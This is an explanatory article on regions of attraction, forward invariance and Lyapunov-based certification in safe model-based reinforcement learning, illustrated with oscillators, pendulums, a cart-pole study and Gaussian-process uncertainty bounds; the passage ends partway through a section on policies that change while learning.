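# Region of attraction and forward invariance in safe model-based reinforcement learning

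## Closed-loop control, regions of attraction and forward invariance

The region of attraction and forward invariance are concepts from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback. A region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which a controlled machine settles at a chosen resting state. A forward invariant set is a set of states that the machine never leaves once inside. In reinforcement learning, a computer improves a controller by trying actions and observing the results. Both concepts matter when this learning happens on a real machine, because the machine will sometimes act on a wrong guess, and they help specify the states in which it can do so safely.

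### States, actions and policies

The state of a machine is a list of numbers that describes its present condition fully enough to predict what comes next. For a pendulum two numbers suffice, the angle and the angular velocity. A pole hinged on a moving cart needs four, because the cart has a position and a velocity of its own. An action is whatever the controller can set, for instance the voltage at a motor. If x is the present state, u the action and x⁺ the state one time step later, a function f describes the machine:

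x⁺ = f(x, u).

In continuous time a differential equation takes the place of this rule, with x′ for the rate at which the state changes.

A policy, or controller, is a rule π that gives an action for each state. The machine and its policy form the closed-loop system x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), whose next state depends only on the present state. The loop runs from sensor to action and back to sensor, which lets a robot correct itself when events depart from the plan (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). An equilibrium is a state that the closed-loop system never leaves if it starts there, such as a pole standing exactly upright over a motionless cart. By convention, the coordinates put the equilibrium at the origin, so x = 0 means the system is at rest where we want it.

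Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy using a reward, or equivalently a cost, assigned to each step. A model-free method adjusts the policy directly from the steps the machine has taken. In model-based reinforcement learning, which *Learning More With Less* (2025) sets out for robots, the computer first fits an approximation of f to data from the real machine and then works out a policy on that approximation. Most of the trial and error happens in the computer, so the real machine has to make fewer attempts. However, the approximation can be wrong, and a policy tuned on it can exploit its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this trade-off between real-world trials and model bias the central tension of the approach.

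### Why the machine has to be able to recover

To learn f, the machine must visit states and try actions whose outcome the model does not yet predict well. Random trial works well in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, but on hardware mistakes have physical consequences. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports several such mistakes from a system in which an AI agent writes and revises the programs that drive real robots. One turn on the spot swung the rear of a robot's base into a cabinet, an unusual arm posture drove an elbow into a camera, and lifting a bucket from a squat overloaded a wrist. The agent made a rule only after each mishap, and followed it from then on.

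Failing while learning is acceptable for some machines. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged robot with about 2,200 dollars of components and a body of 3D-printed parts, designed to withstand the wear of exploration and to be easy to repair. It learns to walk from scratch in roughly an hour of physical experience. This approach depends on the damage from failures being cheap to repair. A car on a road cannot learn this way, because random exploratory actions almost certainly end in a crash, as Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) observe in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*.

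Berkenkamp and colleagues judge an exploratory action by what the car can still do afterwards. If the car can get back to a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane, the action was harmless, even if the model predicted its outcome badly. Safety in this sense depends on the state that follows the action and on the policy that takes over from there. Forbidding every action with an uncertain outcome would also be safe, but the car would stop learning.

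### Invariance and attraction in an oscillator

A weight on a spring with a little friction is enough to separate the notions. Let x₁ be its position and x₂ its velocity, in units that make the equations

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1 x₂.

The equilibrium is the origin. Suppose the designer requires position and velocity both to stay between −1 and 1. The states that meet such requirements form the constraint set, which here is a square.

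The box is not forward invariant. The corner (1, 1) satisfies the constraints, but the velocity there is positive, so the position immediately passes 1 and climbs to about 1.40 before the spring pulls the weight back. Adding a motor would not prevent this, because a force acts on x₂′, while x₁′ equals x₂ whatever the force, so the position still grows. A set is control invariant if, in each of its states, some available action keeps the state inside. The box fails this weaker test too. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that some states satisfy every constraint now but make a later violation unavoidable. A controller that only checks whether the current reading is within limits will detect this too late.

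Now take a disc around the origin. The squared distance from the origin is x₁² + x₂², and its rate of change is

2x₁x₂ + 2x₂(−x₁ − 0.1x₂) = −0.2 x₂²,

which is never positive. The distance cannot grow, so every disc is forward invariant, whatever its radius. The disc of radius 1 also fits inside the box, and a weight that starts in it will respect the constraints for ever. The disc is a cautious answer, though. The state (1, −0.1) lies just outside it, and a weight released there stays in the box too, because it is already moving inwards and friction takes care of the rest.

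The weight eventually comes to rest at the origin, but the formula alone does not prove this, because the distance stops shrinking at each turning point of the swing, where x₂ = 0. At a turning point away from the origin, the spring sets the weight moving again, and friction resumes an instant later. The system can therefore remain without losing distance only at the origin, so by LaSalle's principle it converges there. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) uses the principle in the same way to show that a damped pendulum comes to rest. The oscillator's region of attraction is thus the whole plane, including the corner (1, 1), from which the weight converges to the origin but breaks the position limit on the way.

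Without friction, the term −0.1 x₂ disappears and the state's distance from the origin stays constant, so each trajectory is a circle. The discs are still forward invariant, but the state converges to the origin only if it starts there. A state can therefore stay in a set forever without approaching the equilibrium. It can also leave a set it was meant to stay in while approaching the equilibrium.

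A region of attraction is always forward invariant, because if a trajectory converges, the rest of it after the first step also converges. If a machine's exploratory actions never take it outside its policy's region of attraction, it can always return to that policy and come to rest. If it must also obey constraints such as walls or speed limits, it needs a forward invariant subset of that region that lies within the constraint set.

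### Lyapunov's theorem in discrete time

Proving a region of attraction directly from the definition would require following every trajectory forever. Lyapunov's theorem replaces this with a test of single steps. The test needs a function that serves the same purpose as squared distance did for the oscillator.

Write F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the closed-loop system and let F be continuous. Let v be a continuous function that is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. For a number c > 0, the sublevel set V(c) consists of all states with v(x) ≤ c; many of the papers in this field call it a level set. Suppose that V(c) is bounded and that the decrease condition

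v(F(x)) < v(x)

holds at every state in V(c) except the origin. Then V(c) is forward invariant, and every trajectory that starts in V(c) converges to the origin. A function v with these properties is a Lyapunov function.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) collects the theorem and related results, with proofs. V(c) is invariant because if v(x) ≤ c, then v(F(x)) ≤ v(x) ≤ c, so the next state is also in V(c), and by the same reasoning so is every state after it.

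To prove convergence, we first show that v tends to zero along a trajectory. The values v(x₀), v(x₁), v(x₂), … never rise and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit ℓ. If ℓ were positive, the whole trajectory would lie in the shell of states with ℓ ≤ v(x) ≤ c, which is closed and bounded and excludes the origin. On this shell the drop v(x) − v(F(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a positive minimum γ. Each step would then lower v by at least γ, and after more than (c − ℓ)/γ steps v would be below ℓ, a contradiction. Hence ℓ = 0. The state must therefore tend to the origin, because v has a positive minimum on the part of V(c) outside any small ball around the origin.

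Only the second half needs the strict inequality. If v merely never rises, V(c) is still forward invariant, but the state need not converge to the origin, as the oscillator without friction shows. The condition must also hold on all of V(c), because a sublevel set can consist of several separate pieces and, unlike in continuous time, a state in discrete time can jump from one piece to another in a single step. Berkenkamp and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the gradient of v is zero only at the origin, which makes each sublevel set connected.

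The theorem gives no method for finding v. For a linear system x⁺ = Ax, the problem is completely solved by choosing a positive definite matrix Q and solving AᵀPA − P = −Q for P. Then v(x) = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function exactly when the system is stable. The same v works for a nonlinear system in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium if the linear approximation there is stable. For mechanical systems, energy is a natural candidate. Reinforcement learning provides another with little extra work, the value function of a policy, which gives the total future cost of following the policy from each state. If later costs are not discounted, the value at the next state is the current value minus the cost of the step, so the value decreases at every step with positive cost. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the value function as v in their experiments.

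### Where the function falls and where the state stays

The set of all states at which v decreases is not necessarily safe, because a trajectory can leave it. In the oscillator, squared distance falls throughout the box, except on the line where the velocity is zero, yet the weight leaves the box when it starts from the corner. It later comes back, but in general a trajectory that leaves such a set may never return.

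The lecture slides *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction* carry an explicit warning on this point, with the system

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂

and the function v = (3/2)x₁² − (1/6)x₁⁴ + x₁x₂ + x₂². Its rate of change works out as −x₁²(1 − x₁²/3) − x₂², which is negative everywhere in the strip |x₁| < √3, about 1.73, except at the origin. Start at (1.7, 1), inside the strip. The function is falling there, at a rate of about 1.1. But the velocity is positive and the edge is only 0.03 away, so the state crosses it almost immediately. Beyond the edge the cubic term outweighs the spring and pushes outward, the velocity can no longer drop to zero, and the state never returns.

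The state left the strip even though v kept falling, because a decrease in v only confines the state to lower values of v, and these also exist outside the strip. The remedy is to find the smallest value of v on the edge of the strip, here 2.25, and keep only the bounded piece around the origin where v is below that value. From inside this piece, v would have to increase for the state to reach the edge. The starting point (1.7, 1), where v is about 5.6, is outside this piece.

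In practice, an algorithm looks for the largest c such that the decrease condition holds on all of V(c), and discards states outside V(c), even where v decreases. This V(c) is the certified region, the part of the region of attraction that the algorithm has shown to be safe so far. It depends on the choice of v and usually leaves out some safe states, as the disc left out (1, −0.1).

### The region belongs to the policy

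A machine with a single state variable makes visible how much depends on the controller. Let

x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5x³ + u.

With u = 0, the state grows from any nonzero start. The policy u = −0.7x turns the system into x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³. Each step then multiplies x by 0.5 + 0.5x², which is less than 1 exactly when |x| < 1. With v = x², the decrease condition therefore holds on every sublevel set inside that interval, and the region of attraction is |x| < 1. At |x| = 1 the state stays constant, and for |x| > 1 it diverges.

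The policy u = −1.2x cancels the linear term and leaves x⁺ = 0.5x³. Each step now multiplies x by 0.5x², so the region of attraction is |x| < √2, about 1.41. Starting at 1.2, the state moves under this policy to 0.86, then 0.32, then 0.02, while under u = −0.7x it moves to 1.46, 2.30 and 7.24. The system is the same in both runs, so whether 1.2 is a safe state depends on the policy, and a learning algorithm that changes the policy mid-run may make a safe state unsafe.

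The actions the machine permits do limit how large a region of attraction any policy can have. With no limit on u, the policy u = −1.2x − 0.5x³ would bring any state to zero in one step. If the motor can deliver at most 0.7 in either direction, the strongest correction at x = 1 gives 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 1, which just holds the state in place. When |x| > 1, even full effort leaves the next state farther from zero. The interval from −1 to 1 is then the largest bounded control invariant set, and no policy, learned or designed, has a region of attraction that extends beyond it. Cutting off the policy u = −1.2x at the motor's limit shrinks its region of attraction to |x| < 1, so it loses its advantage. A set is control invariant if some policy can keep the state inside it. Safety filters, which override a learner's action when it would lead out of such a set, need a concrete backup policy that does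 this.

### A cart-pole policy on two models

No formula gives the region of attraction for a system with four state variables and a neural network policy, so Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, estimated it by simulation for a pole on a cart. They wrote two models of their laboratory apparatus. The detailed one, which they call the lab model, is derived from mechanics and includes friction and the motor. The linear one ignores friction and the rotational energy of the parts, and linearizes the equations around the upright position. On each model they trained a small neural network by model-free reinforcement learning, with a reward for every time step in which the cart was within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of upright. Training runs started near the equilibrium, with each state variable within 0.08 of zero.

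For the test they simulated 40 seconds from each of 80,979 starts, spread over a much larger set that included cart speeds up to 10 metres per second. A start counted as stabilised if the cart never went more than 0.2 metres from the centre and the pole was within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second.

| Policy trained on | Simulated on | Starts stabilised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear model | linear model | 26,583 | 33% |
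| linear model | lab model | 16,318 | 20% |
| lab model | lab model | 46,178 | 57% |

The upper two rows use the same policy with different dynamics. The number of successes falls by more than a third, although typical trajectories of this policy on the two models look similar near the equilibrium. In the lower two rows, the dynamics stay the same and the policy changes, and the number of successes almost triples. The region of attraction depends on both the policy and the dynamics, and an estimate made on the training model can overstate it considerably.

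The percentages depend on where Xu and Tran sampled, so they do not measure volume. After a first batch of 5,000 random starts, they sampled in widening neighbourhoods around starts that had already succeeded, to find the outer edge. Their criterion combines convergence with a constraint on the cart's position, and 40 seconds of good behaviour is evidence of convergence, not proof. The lab model is also a simulation, but both policies were run on the real cart, five times each, from a nearly upright start. The one trained on the linear model lost control in three of the five runs and shook the cart hard in the other two. The one trained on the lab model kept the pole up and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. These results agree with the ranking in the simulations but give little information about how large either region is on the hardware.

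### Certifying a region when the dynamics are uncertain

Lyapunov's theorem requires F, but a learning machine has only an estimate of it. Tedrake works through an example, the system x′ = −x + αx³, in which α is uncertain. If α = 1, the region of attraction is |x| < 1. If α is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.5, then v = x²/2 falls for every possible α only where |x| is below √(2/3), or about 0.82. The uncertainty shrinks the region that can be guaranteed, and measurements that narrowed the range of α could enlarge it.

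In most of the work on safe learning the uncertain part is a whole function. Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a known model h, perhaps from textbook physics, and an unknown error g. Their statistical tool for g is the Gaussian process, which turns a set of noisy measurements into a prediction at every input, with a mean and a standard deviation. It rests on a kernel κ(x, z), chosen in advance, that states how strongly the values of the function at two inputs x and z go together. Let y be the list of measured values, s the standard deviation of the measurement noise, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and the measured ones. The prediction after the measurements, the posterior, has mean and variance

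μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The second formula does not contain the measured values y, so for a given kernel the standard deviation depends only on where the measurements were taken. An algorithm can therefore compute in advance how much a further measurement would reduce the standard deviation.

In the earlier example, x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5x³ + u, suppose that the engineer knows the linear part but not the cubic term. Under u = −1.2x, the next state is the unknown function g(x). With a common bell-shaped kernel, κ(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)²/2), noise standard deviation s = 0.1 and one measurement, g(1) = 0.5, the posterior at x = 1 has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. The standard deviation rises to 0.80 one unit away and to almost 1, its value before any data, three units away.

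To use such a prediction for safety, one widens it to the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ and requires the decrease condition to hold for every value in the interval. The error multiplier β has to be large enough for the interval to contain the true value. At x = 1.5, β = 2 gives an upper end of 1.39, which is below 1.5, so the state appears to move inward. It actually moves outward, because g(1.5) = 1.69. With β = 3 the upper end is 1.87, and the state is no longer wrongly certified. At x = 2 even three standard deviations fall short of the true value 4, because a kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1 does not suit a function that grows so large. Schoellig and colleagues show the same effect on a simulated terrain profile, where a wrongly chosen kernel parameter makes the mean drift away from the true profile and leaves the interval too narrow where there are no data.

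Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within β standard deviations of the mean at all states and actions, and after any number of measurements. This is much stronger than the familiar statement that a single Gaussian value lies within two standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The guarantees of methods built on this assumption are only as reliable as the choice of β.

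There remains the gap between the states an algorithm can check, which are finitely many, and the region, which is a continuum. The Lipschitz constant closes it. A function f has Lipschitz constant L on a set if

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L |x − z|

for all x and z in the set, so that L bounds how fast the function can change. It generally depends on the set: for 0.5x³ the smallest possible L is 1.5 on the interval from −1 to 1, and 6 on the interval from −2 to 2. Without some bound of this kind a measurement at one state would carry no information about its neighbours. Berkenkamp and colleagues ask for it from the dynamics and from the policy, since an abrupt policy can make a smooth machine behave abruptly.

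The scalar system under u = −0.7x shows how a check at one point extends to an interval. With v = x², the change in v over one step has Lipschitz constant 2 between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5, v falls by 0.152, so it must also fall at every state closer than 0.152/2 = 0.076, which includes everything from 0.43 to 0.57. A finite grid of such points can cover most of the interval, but not the states closest to the origin. The fall there is only about 0.75x², so the distance that one check covers shrinks faster than the distance to the origin. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from an initial policy that they assume is stabilising on some small set around the equilibrium, for instance because the engineer designed it with the known model h, which tends to be accurate there.

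## A pendulum with a fixed controller: enlarging the certified region by measuring inside it

A small safe set around the equilibrium is enough to start with, because measurements inside it can certify states outside it. The scalar system of the previous section shows the mechanism. Let

x⁺ = 1.2x + bx³ + u,

and apply the policy u = −0.7x, so that the closed-loop system is x⁺ = 0.5x + bx³. The true coefficient is b = 0.5, as before, but the engineer knows only that b lies between 0.2 and 1. Each step multiplies x by 0.5 + bx², so v = x² falls as long as |x| is below √(0.5/b). The largest b still possible decides how far a guarantee reaches. With b = 1 the edge of the certified region is at 0.707, although the region of attraction extends to 1.

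Suppose the machine takes one step from x = 0.7, just inside the edge of the certified region, and a sensor with an error of at most 0.02 reads the next state. Suppose also that the error happens to be zero, so the reading is 0.5215. The cubic term contributes 0.343b, so the reading gives an estimate of b = 0.5 with an error of at most 0.02/0.343 = 0.058. So b is at most 0.558, which moves the edge to 0.946. A second reading, after a step from 0.94, moves it to 0.977. Taking this step at the start would have been unsafe, because if b had been 1, it would have led to 1.30, and the state would then have diverged.

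| Reading at | Uncertainty in b from this reading | Largest b still possible | Edge of the certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | ±20 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | ±0.058 | 0.558 | 0.946 |
| 0.94 | ±0.024 | 0.524 | 0.977 |

The reading at 0.1 is useless because the cubic term there is only 0.001b, too small to detect given the sensor error. Readings near the edge are the most useful in this example, since the unknown term is largest there and the sensor error is the same everywhere. But if every error happens to be zero, further readings at the edge move the edge no farther than 0.979.

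The reading at 0.7 let the engineer certify the state 0.9, which the machine had never visited. This was possible only because the engineer had assumed a form for the dynamics, a cubic term with a single coefficient. If the engineer had assumed only that the next state has Lipschitz constant 2 as a function of the present one, readings at 0.7 and −0.7 would have moved the edge to 0.858, because the bound on the next state loosens with distance from the reading. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a family of methods that similarly start from a small safe zone, fit a model to data from inside it, and use the model to extrapolate across the boundary.

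### From an unknown number to an unknown function

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, applied the same loop of certifying and measuring to a system in which a whole function is unknown. When they presented the work, they asked, "Where is this control policy safe to use?" The policy and the Lyapunov function v stay fixed throughout. As knowledge of the dynamics improves, the algorithm can certify a larger sublevel set V(c).

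They work in continuous time. With the policy inserted, the closed-loop system is

x′ = h(x) + g(x),

where h is the known model and g its unknown error. To obtain a value of g at some state, one measures the rate of change x′ there and subtracts h(x). On a real machine x′ would come from successive readings of the state. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the noise in this measurement is bounded, that the true system has its equilibrium at the origin, and that v decreases on a small initial set S₀ around it.

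In place of the cubic form, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that g has a norm below a known number. The kernel κ of a Gaussian process defines a space of functions, the sums of weighted copies of κ centred at different states, and each function in this space has a norm. The norm is large if the function needs large weights, for instance because it bends sharply. The bound on the norm limits how far g at one state can differ from its measured values at nearby states, and it also gives a Lipschitz constant for g.

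For safety, what matters is the rate at which v changes along a trajectory,

r(x) = ∇v(x) · (h(x) + g(x)),

where the gradient ∇v(x) is the vector of slopes of v. This rate must be negative throughout V(c), except at the origin. Since the formula only adds a known term to g and multiplies by a known slope, a Gaussian prediction of g turns directly into a Gaussian prediction of r. With one state variable, its mean is ∇v(x)(h(x) + μ(x)) and its standard deviation is |∇v(x)| σ(x). In discrete time g would appear inside v, and the square of a Gaussian quantity is not Gaussian, so the calculation would need approximations.

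The pessimistic estimate of r, its mean plus β standard deviations, has to be negative.

### Why a finite grid can certify a continuum

Berkenkamp and colleagues check the pessimistic estimate on a grid, laid over the state space such that every state lies within τ/2 of a grid point. From the bounds on h, g and the slopes of v they calculate a Lipschitz constant L for r. They then require that, at every grid point in V(c),

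mean of r + β · (standard deviation of r) < −Lτ.

As in the earlier check around x = 0.5, the Lipschitz constant extends the result from each grid point to the states around it. The nearest grid point is at most τ/2 away, so half the margin would be enough in the interior of V(c). The full margin helps at the edge, where the nearest grid point may lie just outside V(c), so the algorithm does not check it. In one dimension, there is still a checked point within τ.

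The scalar system illustrates how much the margin shrinks the certified region. Suppose the engineer knows that b = 0.5, so the grid is the only reason for a margin. The change in v has Lipschitz constant 2, as before, so v must fall by more than 0.1 at each grid point when the spacing is 0.05. It falls by 0.147 at 0.90 but by only 0.086 at 0.95, so the certified region ends just short of 0.95. A spacing of 0.01 reduces the margin to 0.02, and the region grows to just short of 0.99. The initial set S₀ has to cover the states next to the origin, because no grid is fine enough to certify them.

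The certified region can thus be too small because the standard deviation is too large, the margin is too large, or both. More measurements reduce the standard deviation and a finer grid reduces the margin, but neither can make up for a lack of the other.

The only drawback of a finer grid is computing time, which rises steeply with the number of state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues used τ = 0.002 for a pendulum. At that spacing, a square of side 1 holds about 250,000 grid points, and a four-dimensional cube of side 1 holds about 62 billion. Bobiti and Lazar (2016), in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, avoid many of these points when the dynamics are known. They begin with large boxes, compute a separate margin for each box from the local slope, and split only the boxes in which the check fails. Because the boxes are independent,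 many processors can check them in parallel. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Measuring where the uncertainty is greatest

The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues runs this check in a loop. It uses bisection to find the largest c for which all grid points in V(c) pass, which works because a larger sublevel set contains every smaller one. The current certified region is the union of V(c) and S₀. The algorithm then selects the state in this region where the standard deviation σ of g is largest. The machine goes there and measures g, the algorithm updates the Gaussian process with the new value, and the search for c starts again.

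In the scalar example, this rule would choose states at the edge, because uncertainty in b makes the prediction of bx³ least certain where |x| is largest. In general, σ may be largest in a gap in the data in the middle of the certified region, where a measurement may do little to move the edge. The rule also ranks states by the uncertainty in g, whereas the check depends on the uncertainty in r, which is σ multiplied by the slope of v. For a quadratic v, the slope increases with distance from the origin, so ranking by the uncertainty in r would favour the edge more strongly. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the algorithm could need less data, and remain just as safe, if it measured only near the boundary of the sublevel set. They also prove that a variant of the algorithm eventually finds the largest safe sublevel set to within a chosen accuracy, which a later section examines.

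The rule works only if the machine can reach the selected state without leaving the certified region. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a steering method that does this, and any method that switches to the policy π at the boundary qualifies. But a machine cannot reach every combination of position and velocity at will. If some certified states are out of reach, the algorithm has to choose among the others.

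Researchers still use the idea of seeking out uncertainty. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) combines an objective that favours high variance with a safety layer designed to keep the state in a set that is control invariant with high probability.

### The simulated pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 0.05 N m s/rad. Its state is the angle from upright and the angular velocity. They limited the motor's torque so that the pendulum cannot recover once it leans more than 30 degrees. At that angle gravity exerts a torque of about 0.37 N m.

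The known model h replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, ignores friction, and uses a mass of 0.10 kg, which is 0.05 kg too light. From this model they computed a linear quadratic regulator, the linear policy that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared torques over time, and they used its associated quadratic function as v. The initial safe set consisted of angles up to 5 degrees and velocities up to 10 degrees per second. Their kernel describes smooth errors that grow at most linearly with distance from the equilibrium. They set β = 2 throughout instead of using the error multiplier from their theory. The section on guessed error bounds discusses this choice.

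After 100 measurements, Berkenkamp and colleagues compared the sublevel sets of v that follow from the uncorrected model, the true dynamics and the learned model. The uncorrected model certified too large a set, including states from which the pendulum falls. The wrong mass could explain this, since in the linear model 0.37 N m would balance a 0.10 kg pendulum at up to 43 degrees. The learned model's set lay inside the true one and was clearly smaller. They attribute the smaller size to the margin Lτ and expect a finer grid to enlarge the set.

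This evidence is modest because the comparison is a picture of one simulated pendulum, without areas or a count of failures over repeated runs. The pendulum study also describes its work as a theoretical foundation whose assumptions may be too restrictive in practice. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) identifies two bottlenecks in this approach, and both appear in the pendulum study: the approach needs a safe set or policy at the start, and the Lipschitz bounds, grid and wide intervals make the result conservative. Kernels are also hard to tune when the state has many dimensions.

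Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020), in *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, avoided the grid by using sum-of-squares programming to check that v decreases. They chose a polynomial kernel, which makes the mean and variance of the Gaussian process polynomials too. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere, so finding such a decomposition proves an inequality at all states, with no margin needed for the gaps between grid points.

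They also dealt with the problem of reaching the selected states, by measuring along a trajectory. On a pendulum with the same 30-degree limit, the trajectory started at rest at 3 degrees. At every moment the exploration controller favoured inputs that raised the variance at the current state, and allowed only those under which v could not increase for any error within three standard deviations. For a pendulum at rest, the data from this one trajectory increased the largest certified angle from about 4.5 degrees to 16.5 degrees.

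Devonport and colleagues also computed a new policy and a new Lyapunov function from the improved model, so the larger certified region is not due to the data alone. The polynomial kernel is also limiting because it rules out errors with jumps.

### When the algorithm cannot choose its data

In *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2023) consider the case where no more measurements can be taken. They start from a list of states xᵢ with measured rates of change fᵢ, and a Lipschitz constant M for the unknown dynamics. At any other state x, the rate of change differs from each fᵢ by at most M|x − xᵢ|. They look for a Lyapunov function that decreases under all dynamics compatible with these bounds. Unlike the 2016 algorithm, their method does not need the engineer to supply v, but it does need a small set around the equilibrium from which the system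 is sure to converge.

In two dimensions, the method divides the state space into triangles and makes v piecewise affine, meaning linear on each triangle. The upper bound on the rate of change of v is convex within a triangle and therefore largest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to bound the rate throughout the triangle. A convex optimisation program can search for v.

The search can succeed only if every state outside the initial set lies closer than |fᵢ|/M to some data point xᵢ. Otherwise a rate of change of zero at that state is consistent with the data, so the state could be a second equilibrium, and no function decreases at an equilibrium. In the continuous-time counterpart of the scalar example, x′ = −0.5x + 0.5x³, the Lipschitz constant between −1 and 1 is M = 1. At 0.7 the speed is 0.18, so a measurement there covers the states from 0.52 to 0.88. At 0.94 the speed is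 only 0.055, so a measurement covers 0.885 to 0.995. A measurement at 0.1 covers 0.05 to 0.15. The data therefore have to be dense wherever the system moves slowly, which in this case is both near the equilibrium and near the edge of the region of attraction.

If a corner of a triangle fails the test, Tacchi and colleagues abort the calculation. The failed corner shows where a measurement is missing, but they can't take it because their data set is fixed. In the scalar example with unknown b, the first reading showed that a second could safely be taken at 0.94. An algorithm with fixed data could also compute that 0.94 is safe, but it couldn't take a measurement there.

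A large data set can make up for this. Tacchi and colleagues certified a region for each of two simulated systems, using 200 measurements in a square for one and 400 for the other, a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator. These measurements cover the whole square, including corners from which the system does not converge. That is harmless in simulation, but on a real machine somebody would have had to bring the system into those states.

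The position of the data can matter as much as their number. Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru (2025) showed this in *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming*. They estimated which states of a one-dimensional system reach the interval from −0.25 to 0.25 after one second. The true region is −0.34 to 0.34, but measurements at −1, 0 and 1 gave a limit of 0.408. When they added a symmetric pair of measurements and varied its position, the estimate came closest to the truth where the pair ruled out most of the possible dynamics. These estimates contain the true region, so they can exclude states but cannot certify any.

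A certified region can also have a hole in the middle. *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025) uses a damped pendulum that hangs down and comes to rest by itself as its test case. With random data and random triangles, the method of Tacchi and colleagues typically left a diagonal strip through the centre uncertified, although every state in the strip converges. Khattabi and colleagues suspect that the fast motion in the corners of the square dominated the optimisation, while the slow states in the strip had too little data. They therefore gave up the fixed data set, refined the triangles in the strip and chose new measurements there.

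*Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice of data part of the algorithm. The algorithm starts with three measurements, one at the equilibrium and two at random states. From the data and the Lipschitz constants, it derives an interval for each component of the rate of change, and a linear program looks for a piecewise-affine v. The algorithm adds a measurement at each corner that fails the check. For the hanging pendulum, the data set grew from 3 to 33, 87 and 147 measurements, and the certified region amounted to 49.81% of the true one. For a backward Van der Pol oscillator, 370 measurements gave 45.53%.

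More data would not necessarily have recovered the missing half for the pendulum. In the last round, v already passed the check at corners throughout the square, but the certified region must be a sublevel set that fits inside the square, and the linear program does not choose v to maximize the size of that set. The percentages also depend on a simplification. Passing the check at a triangle's corners is enough for the whole triangle if the interval bounds are linear on it. This requires triangles that match the pieces of those bounds, a requirement that Khattabi and colleagues relax in their numerical examples.

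The 2026 algorithm can place a measurement anywhere in the square, even where the system would not recover. This is no risk for a pendulum that hangs down, but an upright one could fall. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (Shen, Bichuch and Mallada, 2022) presents a method that needs no model and learns from failures. The method samples short trajectories from a candidate set and corrects the set when it finds a counter-example, which is a trajectory that does not return to the set within a given number of steps. On the upright pendulum, some of these counter-examples would be falls.

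## A pendulum whose controller changes while it learns

Under the fixed policy u = −0.7x, the scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + bx³ + u diverges from any start beyond 1, so the certified region cannot extend past 1, however much data the engineer collects. After the readings at 0.7 and 0.94, the engineer knows that b lies between 0.476 and 0.524, which puts the edge of the region at 0.977. Raising the gain from 0.7 to 1.2 cancels the linear term, so each step multiplies x by bx². Even with b = 0.524, this factor stays below 1 up to |x| = 1.381, so the new policy enlarges the certified region by 41% without new measurements.

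The new policy also makes better measurements possible. A step from 1.38 would have ended in divergence under the old policy but is safe under the new one. If the sensor reading again happens to be exact, this step narrows b to between 0.492 and 0.508 and moves the edge to 1.404, close to the true value of 1.414.

Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) base an algorithm on this interplay of policy and data, for discrete-time systems with an unknown function g. Their Gaussian process takes both the state and the action as inputs, because a model of the closed-loop system under one policy cannot predict how the system would behave under another. They assume in the theory that the Lyapunov function v is given, but in the experiment they compute it along with the policy.

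### An interval for the next Lyapunov value

For a state x and an action u, the Gaussian process predicts the next state with a mean μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u), where σ adds up the standard deviations of all state variables. The decrease condition concerns the value of v at that next state, which is not Gaussian, so Berkenkamp and colleagues bound it with a Lipschitz constant L_v for v. If the true next state lies within βσ of the mean, then v at that state lies within L_v βσ of v(μ). The interval for the next Lyapunov value is therefore

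v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v β σ(x, u).

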